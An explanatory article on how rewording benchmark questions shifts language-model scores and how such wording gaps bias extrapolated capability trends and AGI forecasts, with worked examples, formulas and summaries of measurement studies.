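# Benchmark sensitivity to rewording and the extrapolation of AI capability trends

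## Benchmark scores, rewording and capability trends

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run a model on the set and publish the share it gets right. Forecasters fit a curve to the scores of successive models and extend it to estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability. Most of these scores come from one wording of each question. Rewording the questions without changing their meaning can change a score by a point or two, or by dozens, and the wording's effect on the scores also affects the curve. Many experiments have measured how wording affects scores, but its effect on forecasts is mostly inferred from those experiments and the forecasters' methods.

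### From one question to a score

GSM8K is a widely used benchmark of grade-school arithmetic problems, each of which is called an item. One item describes four books on a shelf. The first is 31 mm thick and the second is 50 mm thick. The third is 5 mm thinner than the second, and the fourth is twice as thick as the first. Their total thickness is 31 + 50 + 45 + 62 = 188 mm.

Evaluators put each item into a prompt template, the instructions and layout that surround every item of the benchmark. A template might contain a line asking for step-by-step reasoning, then "Question:" and the problem, then "Answer:" and a blank. Some templates begin with a few solved examples, which is called few-shot prompting. A grader compares the model's reply with the stored answer and records 1 for right or 0 for wrong. The grader can be either a short program that requires an exact character match or a second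 language model. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026), an IBM study that opens with the bookshelf problem, used a language model so that "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" would count as the same answer.

The score is the average of the marks. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, give it a notation that keeps the template in view. If Y(i, j) is the mark on item j under template i, and the benchmark has J items, then

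S(i) = [Y(i, 1) + Y(i, 2) + … + Y(i, J)] / J

Phi-4, an open-weight Microsoft model, correctly answered 467 of the 500 GSM8K problems that Thakur and colleagues sampled, a score of 93.4%. That is S(i) for a single template i. A hundred templates would give a hundred scores, and a leaderboard usually shows only one of them.

Changing the template also does not raise or lower scores on all items together. Sadrieh (2026) tested four models in a Potsdam master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, and found that a template was rarely the best or the worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variability per example came from the pairing of a particular phrasing with a particular example. Many individual answers can therefore change while the average score stays almost the same.

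### Which changes keep the meaning

A rewording preserves meaning if the correct answer and the information needed to reach it stay the same, even if the words, order or layout change. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Meta, uses nearly the same test. It judges equivalence by the task rather than the model's internals, so two prompts count as equivalent if a person would expect the same answer to both, even if the software that splits text into units for the model splits them quite differently.

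Suppose a benchmark prints the bookshelf problem with four options to choose from. Four equivalent versions might look like this.

| Version | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Starting version | Question: A shelf holds four books. Book one is 31 mm thick, book two 50 mm. Book three is 5 mm thinner than book two; book four is twice as thick as book one. How thick are they together? (A) 168 mm (B) 178 mm (C) 188 mm (D) 198 mm |
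| Paraphrase | Question: Four books stand side by side. The first measures 31 mm and the second 50 mm, the third is 5 mm slimmer than the second, and the fourth is double the first. What is their combined thickness? (same options) |
| Format change | The starting words, with "QUESTION -" in place of "Question:" and each option on its own line |
| Changed option labels | The starting words, with (1) to (4) in place of (A) to (D) |
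| Added persona | "You are an artist arranging a display in your studio." Then the starting version |

In the relabelled version, the right answer is still 188 mm, but its label has changed from C to 3, so the evaluator also has to update the answer key.

Changing 31 mm to 13 mm would make a different problem, and leaving out the sentence about the fourth book would make the problem unanswerable. Mistakes with units are common. The rules of Thakur and colleagues allow "30 minutes" to become "half an hour", but not "8 days" to become "72 hours", because 8 days is 192 hours. Some errors are harder to spot. Romanou and colleagues had a language model check 2,400 items reworded with the four kinds of change most likely to do damage, such as typos and deleted small words. It found five bad items, for example because a broken "greater than" had altered the logic. People checking freely written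 paraphrases reject a much larger share. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had a language model rephrase task instructions, and human checkers rejected 10% of the results on one benchmark and about 16% on another.

The bookshelf problem shows why the check matters. Phi-4 answered 188 mm when the problem came with an artist persona, with a polite request, or with "next" and "following" in place of "second" and "third". When the problem was reworded as a series of smaller questions, Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure caused by wording, but they print only part of the reworded text, and that part contains no measurements. If the rest lacked them too, Phi-4's reply was correct and the rewording was faulty. A language model validated the rewordings, and the study did not compare its judgments with human ones.

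The natural summary of results on a set of sound rewordings is the wording gap, which is the score on the published wording minus the average score on the rewordings. A positive gap means that the published score overstates the model's average performance across the rewordings.

### How the sensitivity became known

Two studies from the early 2020s did the most to make the problem familiar. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of layout alone. They wrote a small grammar that generates prompt formats by varying the separator after a label, the spacing between fields, the capitalization and the style of option numbering. They kept the task, the solved examples and their order fixed. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they sampled ten equivalent formats and measured the difference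 between the best and worst accuracy.

The median difference was 7.5 points. The largest was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 Meta model. Later papers repeat this figure, but it is an extreme from few-shot prompts on one model, and the median better represents an ordinary task. Ten formats are a small sample, so the true range on each task is at least as wide as the measured range. Format also affected comparisons between models. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 led the other by two points or more under one format, the order reversed by at least as much under another format about 14% of the time.

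Mizrahi and colleagues studied the wording of instructions rather than layout. They collected well over a hundred validated paraphrases per task on two of their three benchmarks and ran 20 models on 39 tasks, producing about 6.5 million graded answers. Rankings changed considerably. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first under one instruction and ninth under another with the same meaning. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the score of one model in Google's Flan-T5 family by 28 points on average and raised that of a larger model in the family by 46. This is a model-by-wording interaction, the part of a wording's effect that differs between models, and no choice of a common template can remove it.

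The same study contains an early measurement of the wording gap. In 72.5% of cases on a benchmark of simple language tasks, four OpenAI models of the time scored higher with the original instructions than their estimated average across the paraphrases. For the oldest, davinci, the advantage averaged 21 points.

Newer systems have long since replaced all of these models, so the effect sizes measured in them are not a reliable guide to current ones. However, Romanou and colleagues still measured losses of several points from some kinds of rewording in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two leading models of 2025.

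### Repeated runs and leaked questions

Benchmark scores also vary by chance, which people often confuse with the effect of wording. A language model usually chooses each next word by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can produce a right answer in one run and a wrong answer in another. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes running each model three times on every benchmark with identical prompts, changing only the random seed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. Scores varied more on small benchmarks. On one with 100 questions, the standard deviation between runs averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2.

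Evaluators can turn off the random draw by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely next word. Thakur and colleagues did this so that they could attribute any changed answer to the rewording. However, *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of repeated runs, found that answers still varied at temperature zero, and commercial services seldom guarantee that a repeated request will produce the same output. A study that runs each wording only once will therefore attribute some random variation to the wording. Romanou and colleagues also ran each wording once, so they call their estimate of wording's effect an upper bound.

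The total variance of the scores is the sum of three parts: the variance between items (some are harder than others), the variance between wordings of the same item, and the variance between runs of the same wording. Estimating the last two separately requires several wordings of each item and several runs of each wording. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) separates them this way for tests in which a model has to call software tools.

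Repetition reduces only the third part. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this part prediction variance and distinguishes it from data variance, which comes from the choice of test questions. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou (2026) estimated the limit of repetition using 16 models, 99 programming problems, two prompts and five runs of each. Even endless repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most, since most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems. These figures are for one benchmark at one temperature, but the reasoning about wording applies generally. A thousand runs of a single prompt give a very precise estimate of the score on that prompt, but they don't remove the effect of its wording.

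Contamination means that the test questions were in the model's training data. A model that has memorised a published question may do worse on a fresh paraphrase of it, so a large positive wording gap is a reason to suspect contamination. The gap does not prove contamination, because wording also affects scores when no model has seen any of the versions. Mizrahi and colleagues worried that some of their paraphrases had leaked into training, so they repeated the analysis with instructions that people had written after the models were trained, and scores and rankings shifted much as before. A gap of zero does not rule out contamination either, since a model that has learned the answer to an item, and not just its text, may give that answer under any wording. Task familiarity, which is practice with a kind of question and answer format rather than with the questions themselves, is distinct from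 contamination.

### The curves that forecasters extend

A capability trend is a curve through the scores of successive models. The simplest kind plots the score on one benchmark against release date. In an invented example, the best model scores 40%, 50% and 60% in three successive years. The slope is 10 points a year, and a straight line through the scores reaches 80% two years after the last observation. The date at which an extended trend reaches a chosen score is its threshold date. A wording gap that was the same for all three models would move the threshold date, and one that differed between them would also change the slope.

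A straight-line rise in percentage scores cannot continue for long, because scores stop at 100%. Forecasters therefore often convert scores to logits before extrapolating. The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 2.2 and 99% becomes about 4.6, and the scale has no upper limit. The conversion straightens the curve, but it does not make a saturated benchmark informative again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of the field, reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

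A second kind of trend plots the score against training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. To predict when a score will be reached, the forecaster must also project how fast compute will grow, based on hardware prices and investment. A capability index addresses saturation by combining many easy and hard benchmarks, each with its own wording. A statistical model uses the overlap in models tested to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability, so the series can continue after any one benchmark reaches its ceiling.

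The time horizon measures a model's capability in units of time. Evaluators time skilled people on tasks that range from minutes to many hours, record which ones a model completes, and fit a curve of its success rate against task length. The length at which the curve passes 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. Plotting horizons against release date gives a doubling time instead of a slope in points. The tasks still come with written instructions, so wording may still affect the results.

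Capability trend curves are used to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is, roughly, a system that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. According to a RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates from prediction markets and compute-based models in early 2026 were in the 2030s. RAND discloses that language models did the primary drafting of the report, under the direction of human researchers who checked the facts. The report is intended for US agencies and Congress, national security planners, research funders and the AI laboratories, all of whom act on such dates.

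The report advises them to prepare for several scenarios rather than plan around a single date, and to decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider. One example is an AI system that completes several-week software projects on its own, which is in effect a threshold on the time-horizon curve.

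## How a wording effect changes a fitted trend

A curve through published scores mixes two changes: the change in what the models can do, and the change in how much the published wording helps or hurts them. To separate the two, write the score of each model m in logits as

y(m) = θ(m) + g(m)

Here y(m) is the published logit, θ(m) is the model's average logit over a set of equivalent wordings, and g(m) is the wording gap, measured in logits instead of points. Forecasters fit a line to y because θ is seldom available. They need the line through θ to predict when a model will reach 90% on an ordinary wording, but they can use the line through y, uncorrected, to predict when the published score will reach 90%.

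The straight line is also an assumption, and fitting one to a single benchmark gives only rough forecasts even without a wording effect. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. The simplest fitted the score as an S-shaped function of release date, which is a straight line in logits. In tests on past data, its typical error was 12.5 percentage points, compared with 8.2 for a method that first forecast a composite of several benchmarks.

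Least squares, the standard way of fitting a line, computes the slope as a weighted sum of the scores. The slope of y is therefore the slope of θ plus the slope of g. If t(m) is a model's release date and t̄ is the average release date, then

error in slope = Σ (t(m) − t̄) · g(m) / Σ (t(m) − t̄)²

The earliest and latest models affect the slope of a fitted trend the most. A wording that raises a model's score changes the slope much more if the model is the newest than if it comes from the middle of the period.

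### Constant and changing gaps

On an invented benchmark, the best model scores 50%, 62%, 73% and 82% in four successive years, numbered 0 to 3. In logits, these scores are 0, 0.49, 0.99 and 1.52, and a line fitted to them rises by 0.505 logits a year. The line reaches 90%, or 2.197 logits, at year 4.36. The table shows how subtracting each of three wording gaps from the published scores changes that date.

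| Gap in years 0, 1, 2 and 3 (logits) | Corrected slope (logits a year) | Year the corrected line reaches 90% | Change in threshold date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.505 | 4.36 | none |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.505 | 4.76 | 4.7 months later |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.405 | 5.44 | about 13 months later |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.605 | 4.14 | about 2.7 months earlier |

A constant gap doesn't change the slope, because the deviations t(m) − t̄ add up to zero and still do when they are all multiplied by the same number. It does lower the whole line by 0.2 logits, so at 0.505 logits a year, the corrected line reaches any given level 0.40 years later. The delay is the gap divided by the slope, so the same gap causes a shorter delay on a benchmark where progress is faster. At one logit a year, the delay would be 2.4 months.

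A gap that changes steadily biases the slope by its own rate of change. Suppose the published line is a + bt and the gap is g₀ + g₁t. The corrected line is then (a − g₀) + (b − g₁)t. If the published line reaches the threshold at time T, the corrected line reaches it later by

delay = (g₀ + g₁T) / (b − g₁)

The numerator is the gap extended to the published threshold date. In the growing case it is 0.1 × 4.36 = 0.436 logits, which is larger than any gap in the data. Dividing it by the corrected slope of 0.405 logits per year gives 13 months. A modest trend in the gap therefore causes a larger forecast error than a constant gap of similar size, and the error increases the further ahead the forecaster looks.

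In the shrinking case, the correction brings the date forward even though none of the four gaps is negative, meaning that the published wording never understates a model's score. This happens because the gap line passes through zero at year 3 and reaches −0.14 by year 4.36. The correction therefore assumes that the published wording will soon start to put models at a disadvantage, which may be hard to believe. If the gap instead stays at zero after year 3, the published and average scores coincide from then on, and only one of the two series can continue in a straight line. The date is 4.14 if the average-wording series stays straight and 4.36 if the published series does, and the four data points aren't enough to determine which.

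A change of set-up can alter the trend in real scores as well as their level, although the examples involve more than wording. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compares two earlier projects that tested small models on ten of the same tasks. It plots scores against the models' prediction error on a common body of text. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one project's scores followed a clean trend while the other's rose and fell. The projects differed in task formatting and the number of answer choices, but also in model architecture, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from formatting.

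Pimpale and colleagues forecast when AI agents would solve 90% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Their forecast was March 2026 using the best publicly reported results, and January 2028 using only results from their own simple agent program. The forecasts are nearly two years apart, but the set-ups behind the best public results also had better tools and more computation, so the gap is not an estimate of a wording effect.

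### Scatter that has no trend

Suppose instead that the gaps follow no pattern, and each model's gap is an independent random draw with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The slope is then right on average, but any single fit will miss. A model's gap contributes σ²(t(m) − t̄)² / [Σ(t(m) − t̄)²]² to the variance of the slope. Adding up the contributions and taking the square root gives the standard error:

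standard error of slope = σ / √Σ(t(m) − t̄)²

For years 0 to 3, the squared deviations from the mean year are 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, which add up to 5. With σ = 0.2 logits, the standard error of the slope is 0.2/√5, or about 0.09 logits a year. Wording alone therefore gives the slope a 95% interval of about 0.33 to 0.68 logits a year. If the line pivots around the middle of the data, slopes in this range put the threshold date between years 3.6 and 5.9.

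That range extends about 9 months before the central date and 18 months after it. It is lopsided because the date depends on a distance divided by a slope, which grows quickly as the slope gets small. When Pimpale and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data, the 95% interval for their March 2026 forecast was also lopsided, running from October 2025 to September 2027. Scatter in real scores has many causes, and their method did not isolate the effect of wording.

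Adding models reduces this error. Two models at each date, with separate gaps, would lower it from 0.09 to 0.063, and seven yearly models would lower it to 0.038, mostly because they cover a longer period. Adding questions doesn't reduce it if a template affects the whole benchmark. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, makes this point with a statistical model that has separate terms for questions, prompts, AI models and their pairings. The question term shrinks as the benchmark grows, but the prompt term shrinks only when evaluators average over more prompts.

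He demonstrated the consequence on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two AI models and vote for the better one. He used a language model as the judge, with a single prompt, and calculated the usual 95% confidence interval for samples of different sizes. At 2,000 comparisons, the interval contained the average over all his judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed it around the result of one particular set-up. These prompts instruct the judge, so the result is evidence of how such errors behave but provides little evidence of how large the effect of rewording a question is.

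Scatter from any source also makes forecasts less accurate. *Signal and Noise* (2025) examined 30 tasks on which researchers predicted a 13-billion-parameter model's score from the scores of smaller models, and found larger prediction errors on the noisier tasks. The noise in that study was the variation in scores between successive snapshots of the same model late in training.

Detecting a change in the pace of AI progress is harder still. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) simulated a sudden acceleration and measured how long it took to detect the change from a fitted curve. When they raised the noise from half its baseline level to four times that level, detection took 4.1 times as long on average. The method also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Unmodelled wording effects would add to such noise, so a few favourable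 wordings could hide a real change of pace or be mistaken for one.

### Using one template for every model

An evaluator who puts every model through the same template removes part of the problem. The gap has two components:

g(m) = c + d(m)

The constant c is the template's effect on all models, which might come from unusually clear instructions, for instance. The remainder d(m) is the model-by-wording interaction. The constant does not affect the slope, but it moves the threshold date by c divided by the slope. If d(m) is random, it adds scatter, and if it drifts with release date, it biases the slope even when the evaluator uses the same template throughout.

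The term c cancels only if the same template is used throughout. Suppose that on the invented benchmark the evaluators switch after year 1 to a template that adds 0.2 logits to every model's score. The gaps are then 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.2, so the published slope is too high by 0.08 logits a year, and the corrected line reaches 90% about nine months later than the published one. Series compiled from leaderboards seldom use one template throughout. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that the agent programs behind their best-result data almost always differed from one data point to the next.

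Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open-weight models through 100 templates on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. They ranked the templates for each model and found little agreement between models in any subject, so no template was good for models in general. Within a subject, the gap between a model's best and worst templates averaged about 10 points for most models. The gaps were much smaller when scores were averaged over all subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template. The choice of template therefore affects a trend on the whole of MMLU less than a trend on one of its subjects.

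Messing also found a small effect on MMLU. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, a difference of 0.11 logits, which would move the threshold date on the invented curve by two to three months. He excluded a fifth prompt, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because it changed the required answer format. The evaluation software cut off many of the replies to that prompt. If he had kept it and marked those replies wrong, the prompt's share of the variance in the estimated score would have risen from 2.7% to 70%. The size of a wording effect therefore depends heavily on which wordings are treated as equivalent.

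Agent benchmarks seem to have larger interactions. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing computer commands. The attempts used six "harnesses", the programs that give a model its instructions and tools. The part of a harness's effect that differed between models had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. That is 0.14 logits for a model scoring 50% and 0.22 for one scoring 80%, so the hypothetical σ of 0.2 is reasonable. But harnesses differ in tools as well as text, so the figure for rewording alone may be lower. After Messing allowed for this variation between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

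A larger benchmark would not have helped there either. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives a similar limit for benchmarks that use language models as judges. When a judge favours one system over another, only adding judges, not questions, reduces the bias. By analogy, when a template suits one model better than another, the remedy is to add templates.

### Choosing the best of several wordings

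Developers can try several wordings on a new model and publish the highest score. Random scatter then becomes a positive gap, since the highest of several draws is on average above the mean. If the model's logits under K wordings are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, the expected gap is σ multiplied by the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an integral for that maximum, which in this case is

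E[max] = K ∫ x Φ(x)^(K−1) φ(x) dx

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a single draw falls below x. The result is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The first few attempts bring most of the benefit. Near-identical wordings would bring less than the formula predicts, because their scores are not independent.

With σ = 0.2, choosing the best of ten wordings adds about 0.31 logits to a model's score. If the developers of all four models on the invented curve had done this, every score would be raised equally and the threshold date would be 7 months too early. If only the developer of the newest model had done it, the slope would be too high by 0.09 logits a year and the date about 10 months too early. The error in the slope depends on whether the amount of searching has changed over the years, and developers rarely publish how many prompts they tried.

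The best-documented case of such selection involves versions of a model instead of wordings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it launched Llama 4. To test whether luck alone could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The 17-point difference is unsurprising, since each rating had an error margin of about 20 points, but a developer who could keep only the better rating would have gained from it. The paper's simulation is harder to use because the text reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

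Messing calculated that the expected gain from 27 attempts was 56 rating points with a single language-model judge and a single prompt, and 32 when he averaged over three judges and five prompts. He then projected both results to the number of votes a model typically has at launch. The expected gain fell to 41 points with the single judge and prompt, and to 7 with averaging.

Forecasters can introduce the same bias even if no developer searches for a good prompt. Many trend lines include only models that set a record when they were released. A model is more likely to set a record if it was tested with a wording that happens to raise its score, so the scores in the trend are too high on average. If more models compete for each record over time, the bias probably grows and makes the trend steeper. The size of the effect depends on how closely matched the competing models are.

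### Why percentage points mislead

All these calculations use logits because a percentage point represents a different amount of change at different scores. A drop from 50% to 48% increases the number of errors by 4%, while a drop from 95% to 93% increases it by 40%. In logits, the first drop is 0.08 and the second is 0.36. At the pace of the invented curve, the first equals two months of progress and the second equals eight and a half.

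A gap that is constant in points can therefore still bias a trend. Suppose the published wording raises the scores of all four models on the invented curve exactly 4 points above their averages, which are 46%, 58%, 69% and 78%. In logits, the gap grows from 0.16 to 0.25. Correcting for it lowers the slope from 0.505 to 0.476, and the line reaches 90% seven months later. A gap can also shrink in points while staying constant in logits. A gap of 0.2 logits is 5 points for a model with a published score of 50% but only 1 point for a model at 95%, so a study could report that the wording gap had shrunk by four fifths when it had not changed in logits, the scale used for the forecast.

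There is also a statistical reason to prefer logits. Maia Polo and colleagues model the probability of a correct answer by adding a term for the template to a term for the question, in logits. If the terms were added in percentages, a helpful template and an easy question might together exceed 100%. Ho and colleagues use the same S-shaped curve to relate a score to the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty. With only one benchmark, their capability estimate would be the logit of its score.

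The logit scale has its own weaknesses near the ends. Guessing alone earns about 25% on a four-option test, and some benchmarks contain wrong answer keys, so even a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%. A forecaster who ignores these limits will misjudge the logits close to them. Random error in the logits also grows toward the ends. On a 500-question benchmark, the standard error from the chance selection of questions is about 0.09 logits at a score of 50% and 0.2 at 95%. A wording gap measured on a nearly saturated benchmark can therefore look large in logits even if it comes from only a handful of questions.

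To correct a trend for wording effects, a forecaster needs the signed gap in logits for models released over several years, to see whether it grows, shrinks or stays constant as models improve. Evidence that wording changes many individual answers is not enough, since the average score may hardly change. An estimate of the variance due to wording, such as the one by Romanou and colleagues, is also insufficient because it doesn't show whether rewording raises or lowers scores.

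## How sensitivity to rewording is measured

To measure sensitivity to rewording, researchers write equivalent versions of each benchmark item, check that they keep the original meaning, run the model on every version, grade the replies and summarise the scores. Mistakes in the checking are the most dangerous for a forecaster, because a rewording that changes the meaning lowers the score just as real sensitivity to wording does.

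### Writing the rewordings

Simple programs can make mechanical changes to prompts. Romanou and colleagues used a software library to insert typos and to split or merge words, and their own code to put five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of a prompt. Such rules are easy to run and repeat, but the result depends on their settings. By default, each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo. For two large open-weight models, accuracy mostly kept falling as the researchers increased the number of typos.

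Language models write the freer paraphrases. Thakur and colleagues first used detectors to check whether each problem contained features such as numbers, units or names. They then asked a model only for changes that fit the problem, such as converting units only when it contained them. This left an average of 20 valid rewordings per problem, with a range of 3 to 92.

Paraphrases written by a model may also be easier to answer than those a person would write. Romanou and colleagues suggest that this could be because a model standardises the language of a question, or because models do better on text written by models. The average score over such paraphrases may therefore differ slightly from the average over the ways people would ask the question.

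### Checking that the meaning is intact

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) filtered paraphrases written by GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model. They dropped any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether both versions asked for exactly the same information. A smaller model trained to recognise entailment, meaning that one text follows from another, tested each pair in both directions. Testing only whether the paraphrase follows from the original would not catch a version of the bookshelf problem that left out the fourth book, because that version follows from the original even though the original does not follow from it.

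People then compared about 1,250 pairs and agreed in 92–98% of cases, depending on the benchmark, that the two questions had the same meaning. The remaining few percent can distort the measured wording gap. Suppose a share e of the rewordings is broken and the model fails all of them. A model with true accuracy p then averages p(1 − e), which creates a false gap of e × p. If e is 5%, a model at 50% loses 2.5 points, or 0.10 logits, while a model at 95% loses 4.75 points, or 0.72 logits. The same faulty set would make the wording gap appear to grow as models improved, and a forecaster who corrected for it would put the threshold date too late. This is the worst case, since a model may still guess the intended meaning of a broken question. When Faghih and colleagues repeated the validation with several judges and stricter rules, agreement with people rose and their conclusions did not change.

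In the study by Romanou and colleagues, the language model GPT-5 checked the reworded items and passed 99.8% of those with the four riskiest kinds of change. Three experts also labelled a smaller sample of 35 items for each benchmark and kind of change. They agreed with one another on 89% of the judgments and with GPT-5 on 94%. If the 94% and the 99.8% refer to the same yes-or-no question, most of the 6% disagreement must be items that people flagged and GPT-5 passed, because GPT-5 flagged so few. The true share of damaged items could therefore be several percent for these kinds of change, rather than the 0.2% that GPT-5 flagged.

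The validator that Thakur and colleagues used checked whether a reader who had never seen the original would reach the same answer from the rewording. They swapped the language models in the different roles instead of using a human check. The ranking of the tested models by fragility hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98. The size of the effect was less stable, since the share of problems that at least one rewording turned from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to 36.2% with the same generator but a different validator and grader. The swap supports comparisons between models better than it supports the absolute numbers, and it cannot reveal errors that all the language models share, as the researchers acknowledge.

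*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tests whether language models used as judges give the same verdict when the instruction is reworded. The researchers withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because one template reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated disagreement for every judge. In the new version, a program checks that both templates in a pair request the same set of answers, that neither asks the opposite question, that their vocabulary fits the task and that they are not near-copies. The researchers point out that a pair can pass all these checks and still ask for different judgments.

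Another check is whether the order of the paraphrases matters. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) counted the distinct answers that models gave as the number of paraphrases rose to five, then repeated the count with the paraphrases added in reverse order. The curves were nearly identical, which suggests that the later paraphrases were no worse than the earlier ones, though this check would not detect a fault common to all five.

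A strict grading program can distort the measurement by marking a correct reply wrong when a template leads the model to answer in an unexpected format. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), which used 12 paraphrased templates per benchmark, therefore had a language model compare each reply with the stored answer.

### Summarising the marks

The table below shows an invented model's marks on five items under four wordings, with A as the published one.

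| Item | A | B | C | D | Item average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Score | 80% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 65% |

With K wordings and a mean score S̄, the usual summaries are:

| Summary | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over wordings | S̄ = Σ S(i) / K | 65% |
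| Wording gap | S(A) minus the mean of the other scores | 20 points |
| Standard deviation | √[Σ (S(i) − S̄)² / K] | 16.6 points |
| Range | highest S(i) minus lowest S(i) | 40 points |
| Worst-case accuracy | share of items right under every wording | 20% |
| Best-case accuracy | share of items right under at least one wording | 100% |

If the four wordings are a sample from a larger set, the sum of squared deviations should be divided by K − 1 instead of K, which gives a standard deviation of 19.1 points. Faghih and colleagues include the original question in their average, which here would shrink the gap from 20 points to 15. Worst-case accuracy is lower than the 40% score under the worst single wording because the model fails different items under different wordings.

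Rank correlation compares the order of several models under two wordings. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are n models, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 under one wording and 2, 1, 3, 4 under another, Spearman's ρ between the two rankings is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Romanou and colleagues report that a single kind of change altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. One swap between neighbours is enough to count as a changed order, and with six models it leaves ρ at 0.94. When the prompt contained no solved examples, the most disruptive change, a form of padding, lowered the average ρ to 0.63.

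### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues divide the variance of the individual marks into an item part and a wording part. If p(j) is the average mark on item j and J is the number of items, then

total variance = Σ (p(j) − S̄)² / J + Σ p(j)(1 − p(j)) / J

The first sum measures how much items differ in difficulty for this model. The second measures how much marks on the same item vary between wordings. In the invented grid, the total is 0.2275, with 0.04 from items and 0.1875 from wording. The wording share, which Romanou and colleagues call brittleness, is therefore 82%.

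The benchmark score can be more stable than a large share suggests. Only 0.0275 of the 0.1875 comes from differences between the four overall scores. The other 0.16 comes from wordings affecting items differently. For example, the model gets item 5 right under B and C but wrong under A and D. On a long benchmark, most of these effects cancel out in the average.

This helps to explain two results for MMLU that seem to conflict. Romanou and colleagues attribute over half of the variance to changes in the prompt, while Messing attributes 2.7% to prompts. Romanou and colleagues analyse single marks, and their changes include typos and padding. Messing analyses the error in the average score and varies only the instructions. His formula, leaving out the terms for temperature and for differences between models, is

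error variance of the score = V(item)/J + V(wording)/K + V(pairing)/(J × K) + V(run)/(J × K × R)

where R is the number of runs of each prompt. Here V(wording) is only the effect that a wording has on the whole benchmark. With one wording and thousands of items, the pairing term almost vanishes.

### Separating wording from chance

When estimated from a single run per wording, the wording part is only an upper bound and can be far above the true value. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering an item correctly, whatever the wording. Over many wordings it will fail about a fifth of the time, so the second sum in the split will be close to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, even though wording has no effect.

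Two runs per prompt are enough to estimate how much of the variance is due to chance. If a prompt succeeds with probability q, two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the variance between runs. If a study with many wordings finds a within-item variance of 0.11, and repeated runs disagree on 10% of prompts, then chance accounts for 0.05 of the variance and wording for the remaining 0.06.

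Bellibatlu and colleagues measure sensitivity by agreement instead of variance. They give a judge one instruction twice and a reworded instruction twice, then subtract the agreement between identical prompts from the agreement between different wordings. If a judge's answers agree 98% of the time on identical prompts and 90% across wordings, rewording lowers agreement by 8 points. The subtraction misleads when a judge is erratic, because agreement on identical prompts is already low and rewording can't reduce it much further. They therefore draw no conclusions from cases where agreement on identical prompts is below 90%. One judge looked less sensitive inside an agent program than through a direct connection only because its agreement on identical prompts had fallen more than its agreement across wordings.

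Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for repeated runs because, as Messing notes, it hides the model's uncertainty. If two answers are almost equally likely, a trivial rewording can then change the model's answer even though the probabilities have shifted only slightly.
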